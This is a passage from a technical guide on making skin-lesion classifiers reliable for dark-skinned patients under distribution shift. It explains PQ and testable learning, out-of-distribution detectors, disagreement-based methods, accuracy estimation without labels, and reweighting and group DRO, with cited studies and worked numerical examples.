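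The variant classifier has the same problem. Its training data contains no dark-skin photographs, so assuming that an image keeps its label does not limit what the dark-skin labels could be.

### What each assumption provides

| Assumption | What it provides | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | More data collected in the same way will eventually include dark skin | Read the recruitment records, and look for kinds of target image that never occur in training |
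| Covariate shift | Labels learned for one kind of image remain correct for that kind | Compare labelled images from both populations |
| Bounded shift | A ceiling on the error in use | Compare the mix of unlabelled images, and separately justify a limit on how much the labels can change |
| A feature with the same relation to the disease on all skin | Error rates measured on light skin for each value of the feature | Use medical studies, then confirm on diagnosed dark-skin cases |

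Together, overlap and covariate shift justify correcting the mix of images with importance weights. If no kind of image is more than Λ times as common in use as in training, they also guarantee that the error in use is at most Λ times the training population's error. For example, if dark skin rises from 5% of images to 40% and nothing else changes, Λ is 8, so an overall error of 2% could rise to at most 16%. For the variant, no value of Λ is large enough, because dark skin's share of the training population is zero.

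Other bounds depend on how far the images have shifted rather than on how often each kind occurs. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an upper limit on the extra error, based on a computable measure of shift and subject to constraints on regularity and complexity. Some constraint on the labels is essential, because in the interleaved example every target point lies next to a training point and the labels can still be completely different.

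The shared-feature assumption is the most promising one for a population with no labelled images, because it can be used to estimate error for people who are absent from the data. Suppose a classifier calls a lesion malignant when its border is irregular. On light skin, it is wrong for 20% of irregular lesions and 5% of regular ones. If the same rates hold on dark skin, and 30% of dark-skin lesions are irregular, its error on dark skin is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%.

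That prediction could fail if software measures borders less accurately on dark skin. There is reason to expect this because brown moles contrast weakly with brown skin, and Paxton and colleagues linked this weak contrast to worse outlines. The prediction could also fail because melanoma in Black patients more often grows on the palms, soles and nails, where an irregular border may mean something else. Testing the feature on several lighter skin types could disprove the assumption but couldn't prove that it holds for the darkest skin.

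### What unlabelled images add

Photographs of dark skin are easier to obtain when nobody has to diagnose the lesions. In the border example, a developer could use these unlabelled photographs to count how many lesions have irregular borders. The developer could also use them to detect errors. Suppose two classifiers both do well on light skin but disagree on 40% of unlabelled dark-skin images. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so at least one is wrong on 20% or more of those images. Agreement is weaker evidence that the classifiers are accurate, because both may rely on the same misleading cue.

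In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), Ben-David and Urner proved that in some settings, unlabelled target data can reduce the number of labelled source examples required to the number needed for ordinary learning. But even under strong assumptions, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible photographs is enormous.

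Unlabelled images also can't reveal a change that affects only the diagnoses. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that decline uncertain cases, compares this with a change in how common each class is. When unfamiliar requests rose to 30% of the total, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact class frequencies restored it to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of cases. When the outcomes changed but the inputs did not, weights computed from the inputs could not correct the problem.

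### PQ learning: refuse the cases that the data cannot settle

PQ learning lets a classifier decline cases, which is called abstention. It takes its name from *P*, the training distribution, and *Q*, the target distribution. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, require a PQ learner to produce a classifier and a set of images on which it will answer. With high probability, two rates must then be small:

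- the share of all target images that the classifier accepts and gets wrong
- the share of new images from the training population that it refuses

The PQ error is a fraction of all target images, including refused ones. A classifier that accepts 10% of dark-skin images and misclassifies half of those it accepts has a PQ error of only 5%. A developer should therefore also look at the error among accepted images.

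Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training images and unlabelled target images. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled images.
2. Search the same family for a model that agrees with *h* on the training images but disagrees with it as often as possible on the target images not yet refused.
3. Refuse every image on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such model disagrees with *h* on more than a chosen share, ε, of the target images.

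This works if the true labelling rule belongs to the family. The true rule agrees with *h* on the training images, so the search in step 2 could have found it. When the search stops, *h* therefore accepts and mislabels at most a share ε of the target images.

If the family contains both rules A and B, Rejectron refuses every dark-skin image in the target sample, so it avoids mistakes on these patients by giving them no diagnosis.

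The guarantee for future images depends on the VC dimension *v* of the family, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. With *n* labelled training images and *n* unlabelled target images, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the PQ error is at most 2ε and the refusal rate on the training population is at most ε, where

ε = √(8*v* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

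Linear classifiers on nine features have a VC dimension of 10. At 95% confidence, the variant's 950 training images give an ε of about 0.85, so the upper bound on the error exceeds 100%. With 100,000 images of each kind, the error is at most 20% and the refusal rate at most 10%. A family with a VC dimension of one million, plausible for a modern network, would need about 20 billion images of each kind for the same bounds. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families no method can improve on the square-root rate.

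The guarantee does not limit refusals on dark skin when overlap fails. The refusal rate on the target population is at most the rate on the training population plus the total variation distance between the two. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no images in common. For separate light-skin and dark-skin populations it is 1, so the limit is at least 100%. If overlap holds and no kind of image is more than eight times as common in the target population as in the training population, a 1% refusal rate in training means at most 8% in the target population.

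Noise weakens the guarantee. If the best model in the family has an error rate of up to 2% in both populations, no learner can guarantee a PQ error and a refusal rate that are both below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten letters, not medical photographs. They trained classifiers on lower-case letters and tested them on a mixture of lower and upper case. A simplified version of their method learned to distinguish training images from test images. The images it refused to classify were mostly capitals, and its error rate on the rest was low. SelectiveNet, an existing method that doesn't use unlabelled target images, also had a low error on this test, 0.81%. But its error was 77% when the test set contained many near-copies of letters the original classifier had misclassified. Unlabelled target images can therefore matter a great deal, though perhaps less when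 the shift is as visible as a change of case or skin tone.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning for accuracy gaps like those in *Gender Shades*. They recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all, because refusing to classify images of one group more often can also harm that group. Collecting more data is less practical for a very rare disease, but the warning about unequal refusals still applies.

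### Testable learning: accept or decline the whole population

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) either accepts or rejects the target population as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines it by two conditions. Soundness means that if the method accepts, its classifier has low target error with high probability. Completeness means that if the source and target images have the same distribution, the method accepts with high probability.

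Completeness doesn't require the method to accept a population that merely resembles the training population, so a method could decline every population with darker skin and still satisfy both conditions.

One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. It gives no answer if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between the training distribution and the target images. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. The number of moments to compare rises quickly. With 100 features and products of up to four of them, there are about 4.6 million. Between photographs of light skin and dark skin, the difference in average brightness alone might be enough for the algorithm to give no answer.

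Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan cover linear classifiers, combinations of several linear classifiers, decision trees and small logical formulas. Most of the results assume that the training inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or are uniformly random binary strings. For some other families of models, the methods take exponential time. When no model is perfect on both populations, the certified error includes a multiple of λ, and they prove that no TDS method can avoid this dependence. So even if the method accepts, the developer needs a reason to believe that one model in the family works on both light and dark skin.

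### Recent extensions, and the gap to image classifiers

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) provided the first efficient PQ algorithms for several families, given a well-behaved training distribution. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made PQ learning much faster for several families, including rules of the form "these signs together, or those signs together". They also sharpened the error guarantee for imperfect models:

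PQ error ≤ target error of the best shared model + (its source error + the lowest possible source error) / *r* + ε

Here *r* is the permitted refusal rate on the training population. If *r* is 10%, the lowest possible light-skin error is 1%, and the best shared model gets 1% wrong on light skin and 2% on dark skin, the ceiling is 22% plus ε. It is this high because both light-skin error rates are multiplied by ten.

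*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS guarantees for neural networks. They cover networks of fixed depth that predict a number rather than a class, and they require training data without too many extreme values. The algorithm is fast for one type of network with a single hidden layer, but for more general networks its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer.

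Assumptions about the training data are hard to avoid. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that PQ and TDS learning are equally hard without such assumptions. In that setting, both are believed to be computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. An efficient method is possible if the learner can request the correct label for any input of the kind found in training. This is unrealistic for skin lesions, because an image that doesn't come from a patient has no lesion to biopsy.

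Some of these assumptions can't be verified either. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) notes that no finite number of samples is enough to test whether an unknown distribution is the standard Gaussian. This matters less for linear classifiers, because Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan point out that a test of narrower properties can replace the assumption.

The latest improvement to the domain-adaptation bound does not remove λ. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the separate source-error term by training the model differently. The developer can calculate the new training target from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The bound is then λ plus a measure of divergence and a small allowance, so the two-rules argument still applies.

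None of these results certifies a deep network that classifies photographs. The networks are too flexible for the sample-size formulas, photographs don't follow the assumed distributions, and Rejectron requires finding the best model in a family, which standard training doesn't guarantee. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) proposes certificates for deciding whether to update a model after deployment. It includes experiments on image networks but describes that part as "diagnostic, not a neural certificate".

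A developer could freeze an existing network and seek a guarantee only for a linear classifier on a few of its features. This would lower the VC dimension, but the developer of the lesion classifier would still need far more than 950 labelled images. They would also need medical evidence that a linear rule on those features can work on both light and dark skin. If the frozen features have lost the signs of disease on dark skin, λ will be large, and the linear classifier cannot recover those signs.

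## How to detect images and groups the model was not trained on

No current guarantee covers a deep network that diagnoses photographs, but a developer can add a check that flags unfamiliar images before anyone relies on the network's answer. The check computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. The score may come from the classifier's confidence, the image's distance from the training images, or disagreement between several models. None of these requires knowing the correct diagnosis for the new image, so a developer can use them even for the variant of the invented lesion classifier that has no dark-skin images.

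### Low confidence

A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each label, then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in "malignant" = e^*z*(malignant) / (e^*z*(malignant) + e^*z*(benign))

Raw scores of 2 for malignant and 0 for benign on one image give a confidence of 88%, and scores of 0.4 and 0 on a second image give 60%. With a cutoff of 70%, the detector would flag the second image and pass the first.

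A classifier's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between labels, so it can be high even for an image that resembles nothing in the training data. If a classifier has learned to treat dark surroundings as a sign of melanoma, darker skin makes it more confident in that diagnosis. Attia and Mukherjee's baseline classifier gave one harmless lesion a 46% probability of melanoma, which rose to 90% after they darkened only the surrounding skin. A rule that flags predictions below 70% confidence would have flagged the correct benign prediction for the original photograph and accepted the wrong melanoma prediction for the darkened one.

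Averaging the predictions of several ordinary networks doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar images. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained groups of four networks on five types of object and tested them on pictures of other things. The confidence of their averaged predictions was often above 90%.

### Distance from the training images

A distance detector ignores the answer and compares an image's features with those of the training images. The simplest version measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest training image. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which for features *x* is

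*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training features for one diagnosis, and Σ measures how much they vary and how they vary together. The detector uses the smallest *d*² over all diagnoses. Dividing by the variation makes unusual changes count for more. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, a change of 2 from the average adds 4 to *d*² for the first and 16 for the second.

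Attia and Mukherjee use a score called R², computed in four steps:

1. Run 1,500 training images through the network and record the average of their features, μ.
2. Find the 64 directions in which those features vary most. These form the rows of a matrix *V*.
3. For a new image, rebuild its difference from the average using only those 64 directions.
4. Calculate the share of the squared difference that the rebuilt version captures.

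As a formula,

R²(*x*) = 1 − ‖(*x* − μ) − *V*ᵀ*V*(*x* − μ)‖² / ‖*x* − μ‖²

If an image's features lie 10 units from the average and the rebuilt version leaves a remainder of 2 units, R² is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. A second image at the same distance with a remainder of 3 units scores 0.91. Attia and Mukherjee set the cutoff at 0.9426, the 5th percentile of scores on 1,498 validation images, so only the first image passes.

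The score accepted 93.3% of 342 test images from HAM10000, the mostly light-skin dataset used for training, but only 63% of 100 dark-skin images from an external archive. That difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that skin tone was the cause, because the external images also came from other clinics and devices. Attia and Mukherjee also note that HAM10000 contains mainly early, flat lesions.

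A better control would be a set of light-skin images from the same external archive, matched to the dark-skin images on clinic, device, diagnosis and disease stage. If the score accepted about 63% of the light-skin images too, skin tone would explain little of the drop, but if it accepted about 93%, the clinic and device could not explain it. With 100 images in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points in acceptance rate.

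The formula also measures only the direction of an image's difference from the average, not its size. An image that differs ten times as much as any training image still scores 1 if the difference lies entirely within the 64 familiar directions. If overall brightness is one of those directions because the training photographs varied in exposure, a very dark image could pass easily.

R² ignores the size of a difference, and the results suggest that this matters in practice. Attia and Mukherjee measured how far the average of each feature moved between the training images and the dark-skin images. The mean shift was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary test images. Yet the average R² of the dark-skin images was 0.929, so about 93% of the typical image's squared difference lay in familiar directions. A Mahalanobis distance counts size, so it might have flagged more of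 these images.

At these rates, the detector would refuse 50 of the 1,000 light-skin images in the invented classifier's test set (5%) and about 22 of the 60 dark-skin images (37%). A flag would therefore reveal little about skin tone, since most flagged images would show light skin and 38 dark-skin images would pass. The classifier in Attia and Mukherjee's study was more accurate on the dark-skin images that passed, but a developer can't assume the same of another classifier.

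### Testing the detectors on skin images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) reports results separately by skin tone. The researchers trained a network on dermatoscope images, then tested whether detectors could pick out photographs from SD-198, a collection taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones. For their own detector, they first add a small distortion to each image. The detector then compares the activity of each unit inside the network with its usual range on training images, and searches for the set of units that is jointly most unusual.

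The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a detector ranks a random SD-198 photograph as more unusual than a random familiar image:

| Detector | Light skin (986 images) | Intermediate (1,278) | Dark skin (326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| ODIN (a refinement of confidence) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Scan of internal activity | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The confidence methods were slightly worse at detecting the dark-skin photographs, and the scan was slightly better. All the photographs differed from the training images in camera and often in disease, so the test can't show how a detector would perform on a familiar disease on dark skin photographed with a familiar dermatoscope. Kim and colleagues also assigned the tones with ITA, the pixel measure that can't distinguish shadow from dark skin.

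A detector that works for one kind of unfamiliar image can fail for another. Kim and colleagues' scan had an overall AUROC of 0.91 on SD-198. But on two diseases left out of training, photographed in the same way as the training images, it scored 0.48 and 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Plain confidence scored 0.81 and 0.73 on the same two diseases. Only 19 of the images of these diseases showed dark skin, too few for a useful comparison by tone. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021) warned that developers must test such detectors on a wider range of skin colours before using them in practice.

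In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) shows that the training method can disable a detector. Tran examined networks trained to make images from two skin-lesion collections hard to tell apart. One collection was a dermatoscope archive that supplied the labelled training images, and the other was a set of smartphone photographs. This training resembles the approach from the previous section of computing similar features for light and dark skin. Tran tested eight detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distances and methods based on the classifier's raw scores.

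The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.45. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate the smartphone photographs as more typical than new images from the training archive. Simple classifiers trained on the same features to separate the two collections reached 0.72 to 0.81, so the features still contained information that distinguishes them. On one ordinary network, five of the detectors averaged 0.83. But that network also had a different design and 2,048 features instead of 16, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training method caused the failure. Tran didn't test skin tone, but a developer who tries to remove tone from a network's features should check whether the detector still responds to dark skin.

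That check needs only unlabelled photographs. Tran trained a separate classifier to distinguish such photographs from the training images, but this is less useful as a detector because it could flag nearly every dark-skinned patient, including those the lesion classifier diagnoses correctly.

### Disagreement between models that fit the same data

Disagreement methods look for different rules that would explain the same training labels. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of the company Aligned AI, illustrates the idea with an old and probably untrue story about an army's tank detector that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. They recreated it by training an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training images perfectly, but it had learned brightness,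 so it failed on unlabelled images where brightness no longer indicated a tank.

Their algorithm then used the unlabelled images to produce a second classifier that also fitted the training labels. Leask and colleagues looked at the images on which the two classifiers disagreed most strongly, and two pictures were enough to show that one responded to brightness and the other to tanks. The post reports no accuracy figures and doesn't explain the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was told that a paper would follow. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) later described an Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, but for an agent that plays a video game.

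Stuart Armstrong uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept sensibly to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of pictures that each contain two zeros or two ones, one above the other. A person sees two possible rules for classifying them, based on the top digit or the bottom one, but a classifier could also use any single curve of either digit. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ, and therefore which rules are worth distinguishing.

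Two published methods show how to do this. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Training minimises

error on labelled images + λ₁ × dependence between the heads on unlabelled images + λ₂ × departure from the expected mix of labels

Each head must therefore fit the labelled images, while its predictions on the unlabelled images should be statistically independent of the other heads' predictions. If two heads each classify half of the unlabelled lesions as malignant, independence means they agree on about half of the lesions. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than total disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of another would be using the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

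Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains the models one after another. The first learns in the usual way. The second must fit the same labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images:

penalty = −ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities of "malignant". The penalty is 1.71 if both are 0.9, but falls to 0.20 if *p*₂ is 0.1 instead.

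One lesion classifier might rely on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and another on the irregularity of the mole's border. If both cues predict the labels on photographs of light skin, the two models could still disagree on photographs of dark skin, where the contrast is weaker.

The developer then has to choose a model. To do this, Lee and colleagues ask for the correct labels of the images on which the heads disagree most, 16 by default. In one test, the training images showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land, so the background perfectly predicted the label. DivDis's accuracy on its worst group was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. In tests of this kind, DivDis with four labels from the new population beat two other methods that used 128. A few biopsied dark-skin cases are far easier to obtain than the hundreds needed to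 measure a moderate error gap.

Without such labels, a person can inspect heat maps showing which part of an image each head uses. This works when one head uses the bird and the other uses the water. It would help less with contrast and border irregularity, since both involve the edge of the mole.

D-BAT's gains depend heavily on the data. On tissue images from different hospitals, it raised tumour detection accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from another hospital. On photographs of household objects in different styles, it barely improved a single model's accuracy.

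In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), D-BAT worked best when the misleading cue always pointed to the wrong answer in the unlabelled images, while DivDis worked best when the cue was right half the time. Moving away from the best setting lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best choice of network and pretraining lowered it by up to 20 points, and training more than two models gave no meaningful improvement. A developer with no diagnosed dark-skin images doesn't know how often a cue learned on light skin is right on dark skin, so they can't tell which method suits the data.

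Skin tone creates a further difficulty for D-BAT, because the second model could satisfy the training goal by reversing the first model's answers on dark skin alone, like rule B in the previous section, without learning any new sign of disease. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when a model can more easily tell the unlabelled images from the training images than learn a different feature. That is a risk here because dark skin is easy to tell from light skin.

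Disagreement among the models can still serve as a warning. In the test with unfamiliar objects, D-BAT's averaged confidence was mostly below 70%. Its accuracy on familiar objects was 91.2%, close to the 92% of ordinary networks. A developer could flag lesions on which the models disagree and ask a dermatologist which visible sign might explain the disagreement.

### Finding groups nobody labelled

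All these detectors can flag single images, but a developer also needs to know whether the errors are concentrated in one group. Slice discovery can help find such a group when the test images have diagnoses but no skin-tone labels. The developer runs the classifier on the test images, marks each answer right or wrong, and uses software to group images with similar features. A person then looks at the groups with the highest error rates and tries to name what the images in each group have in common. The features can come from a separate foundation model, which is trained on very broad data, in case the classifier's own features don't represent the relevant difference.

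For the invented classifier, the software might find a group of 70 images, most of them showing dark skin, with 20 errors. But searching many groups also turns up high error rates by chance. The classifier makes 118 errors on its 1,060 test images. If the software divided the images into 50 groups of about 21, and the errors were spread among them at random, the worst group would still have an error rate of about 29% on average. That is almost the same as the true 30% rate on dark skin, so the developer would need new images to tell whether a group's high error rate was real or due to chance.

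Slice discovery also depends on the diagnoses. A group will look normal if its labels contain the same mistakes as the classifier's answers.

If a population is missing from the data, the test set has no images of it to group. The developer can instead combine the training images with unlabelled photographs from the clinic where the system will be used, and look for groups made up almost entirely of clinic photographs. A person looking at these groups can see that the training data left out dark skin, or perhaps the soles of the feet. The developer can identify what is missing this way, but can't measure the system's error rate on it.

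### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that a hospital adopting a system will probably have no expert labels of its own, and that a system that was fair elsewhere may not be fair there. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images alone.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images, using a confidence threshold set on labelled ones. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled light-skin test images right. The developer finds the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 images exceed, say 72%, and then runs the classifier on 200 unlabelled dark-skin photographs. If its confidence exceeds 72% on 150 of them, the estimated accuracy on dark skin is 75%. This works if confidence falls in step with accuracy as images become less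 familiar.

Another method uses agreement between models. The developer trains several networks and measures how often each pair agrees on light skin and on dark skin. If the points lie close to a straight line, the developer assumes that accuracy follows the same line:

accuracy on dark skin ≈ *a* × accuracy on light skin + *b*

The slope *a* and intercept *b* are estimated from the agreement rates, which can be calculated without diagnoses. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −3 points, a classifier that is 90% accurate on light skin would be about 78% accurate on dark skin. The percentages may need rescaling before the points form a line, and accuracy is not guaranteed to follow that line in a new population.

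*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* also describes a way to estimate performance gaps between demographic groups for systems that trace anatomical structures. It builds on reverse classification accuracy, which treats the system's outline on a new image as correct and uses it to train a second model. The second model then outlines older images for which experts have drawn the true outlines. Poor results suggest that the first outline was wrong. This method could apply to software that traces the edge of a mole. But if the new image shows dark skin and all the older images show light skin, the second model might do badly even if the first outline was right.

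The confidence and agreement methods both fail when a classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose 40 of the 200 unlabelled dark-skin photographs show melanomas, and the classifier labels all 200 lesions benign with more than 72% confidence. Average thresholded confidence estimates its accuracy at 100%, but its true accuracy is 80% and it misses every melanoma. Other networks trained on the same light-skin images may rely on the same cue and agree with it. R² will also fail to flag the photographs if they differ from the training images only in directions in which those images already vary.

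D-BAT's reasoning gives a more cautious estimate. If at least one model in the family is right on both populations, the first model's error on dark skin is at most the largest disagreement it could have there with any model that fits the light-skin labels equally well. For a flexible network, this upper bound may be close to 100%, because the family includes rules like B.

Five biopsied melanomas are enough to expose a classifier that misses nearly every melanoma on dark skin, but too few to measure a moderate error gap. A classifier that caught 90% of these melanomas would miss five independent ones in a row only about once in 100,000 tries.

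## How to reweight and adapt when a few images exist

A developer can use a few diagnosed images of dark skin to detect a serious failure and to reduce it. The simplest way to reduce it is to give each of these images more weight in training. Other methods retrain only part of the network or adjust its predictions for how common each disease is at a new clinic.

### Importance weights

An importance weight is how common a kind of image is in use divided by how common it is in the training data. During training, the developer multiplies each image's loss by its weight. The loss measures how far the classifier's answer is from the correct label.

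To make the invented classifier's 950 light-skin and 50 dark-skin training images count equally as groups, the weights are

light skin: 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53

dark skin: 0.50 / 0.05 = 10

Each group then carries half of the total weight, but half of the training average now depends on 50 images. The effective sample size measures this cost. For weights *w*, it is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

With equal weights, the effective sample size would be 1,000. Here Σ*w* is 1,000 and Σ*w*² is about 5,260, so the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is about 190. The weighted average is about as uncertain as a plain average over 190 images, half from each group. If only one of the 1,000 images showed dark skin, its weight would be 500 and the effective sample size would be four. With no dark-skin images, the weight formula divides by zero and there is no image to weight, so reweighting does nothing for the variant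 classifier.

Weights are also useful in testing. For a clinic where 40% of patients have dark skin, the original classifier's expected error is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, compared with 11% on the unweighted test set. The 95% interval for the weighted estimate is wide, about 13% to 23%, mostly because the test set has only 60 dark-skin images.

In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) weight images without sorting skin into groups. They measure how far the ITA values in an image are from those of a typical training image, then give more weight to images at rarer distances. They tried twelve measures of distance on three networks and reported that several worked better than weights based on skin-type categories. With so many measures, one is more likely to do well by chance. Distance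 from the typical image also doesn't distinguish very dark skin from very pale skin, and a badly underexposed photograph of light skin would look rare too.

### Why a flexible network can ignore the weights

If a classifier gives the correct label a confidence *p*, the usual loss is −ln *p*. A large network can fit every training image, so training it for a long time might raise *p* to 99.99% for all of them. The loss on each image is then 0.0001, or 0.001 if the image has a weight of 10. Training can push both losses towards zero at once, so the image weights no longer create a trade-off between the groups.

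Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting images of one animal up to 256 times as heavily as images of the other. The weighting strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear effect on how many test images they labelled "dog". *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and found the same pattern.

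The theory is clearest for linear models. If a line can separate the two classes, long training moves the model's boundary towards the line with the widest margin. The position of that line depends on where the nearest points lie, regardless of their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the weights lose their effect.

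Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images, restores some of the effect of weighting. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, so the large parameters needed for extreme confidence increase the loss. The network then has to leave some loss on the training images, and the weights given to those images influence where it remains. Stopping training early has a similar result. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. They also found the L2 penalty difficult to use in practice, because the developer has to set the strength of the weighting indirectly, through a penalty designed for something else.

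### Worst-group training

Fixed weights depend on how rare a group is. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead sets the weights according to how badly the classifier is doing on each group. Its objective is to minimise

the largest value, over all groups *g*, of the average loss on group *g*

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the version that most later studies use:

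1. Give every group the same weight *q*.
2. Compute the loss on a small batch of training images from each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a chosen step size, then divide all the weights by their total.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss, with each group's influence proportional to its weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the loss is 0.2 on light skin and 0.8 on dark skin, and the step size η is 1, the weight on dark skin rises from 50% to 65% in one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 95% after five steps. In practice, η is usually much smaller. Once the dark-skin loss falls below the light-skin loss, the weight on dark skin starts to fall.

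Group DRO needs regularisation for the same reason fixed weights do. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were the rarest group. With the usual settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, although both were almost perfect on the training images. With an L2 penalty 1,000 times as strong, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training's fell to 37.8%.

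When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation separately for each method, accuracy on the worst group was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with fixed weights and 88.9% with group DRO. Fixed weights therefore achieved most of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training. On a language task, however, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did much better.

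They also proposed adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's number of training images and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. This gives small groups extra priority because the network is more likely to memorise them. With *C* = 1, the invented classifier's loss would rise by 0.14 for dark skin and 0.03 for light skin.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by both the correct answer and the other attribute. For the lesion classifier, this would mean four groups based on diagnosis and skin tone, such as malignant lesions on dark skin. If one in five dark-skin images shows a melanoma, that group has ten training images, compared with 1,387 images of blond men in the celebrity dataset.

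### Hard images as a substitute for group labels

Many lesion datasets have no skin-tone labels, so researchers have looked for ways to protect a group without knowing who belongs to it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes reducing the loss on the hardest images. Reducing the average loss on the worst 5% of images protects every group that makes up 5% of the dataset, because no such group can have a higher average loss than those images. However, training may concentrate on hard images that have nothing in common.

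Adversarial reweighting, which Lahoti and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to avoid this by adding a second network. The second network raises the weights of whole regions of similar images where the classifier has a high loss, and the classifier is then trained to reduce the weighted loss.

Just Train Twice (2021) is simpler. The developer trains a classifier briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the training images the first got wrong. If the first classifier misdiagnoses 95 of the 950 light-skin images and 15 of the 50 dark-skin ones, and each of these images counts six times in the second training, dark skin's share of the training weight rises only from 5% to 8%. Most of the extra weight goes to the misdiagnosed light-skin images.

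Methods that train without group labels often still need some to choose settings. In experiments on skin lesions and other images, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) chose between versions of Just Train Twice by each version's accuracy on the labelled validation group where it did worst. GEORGE, another method in the comparison, uses no group labels at any stage. It clusters images with similar features and runs group DRO on the clusters. Whether the clusters correspond to skin tone depends on which differences dominate the features.

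### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned useful signs of disease but give too much weight to a misleading cue when it combines its features into an answer. Deep feature reweighting therefore freezes the features and retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. These images should preferably not come from the original training set.

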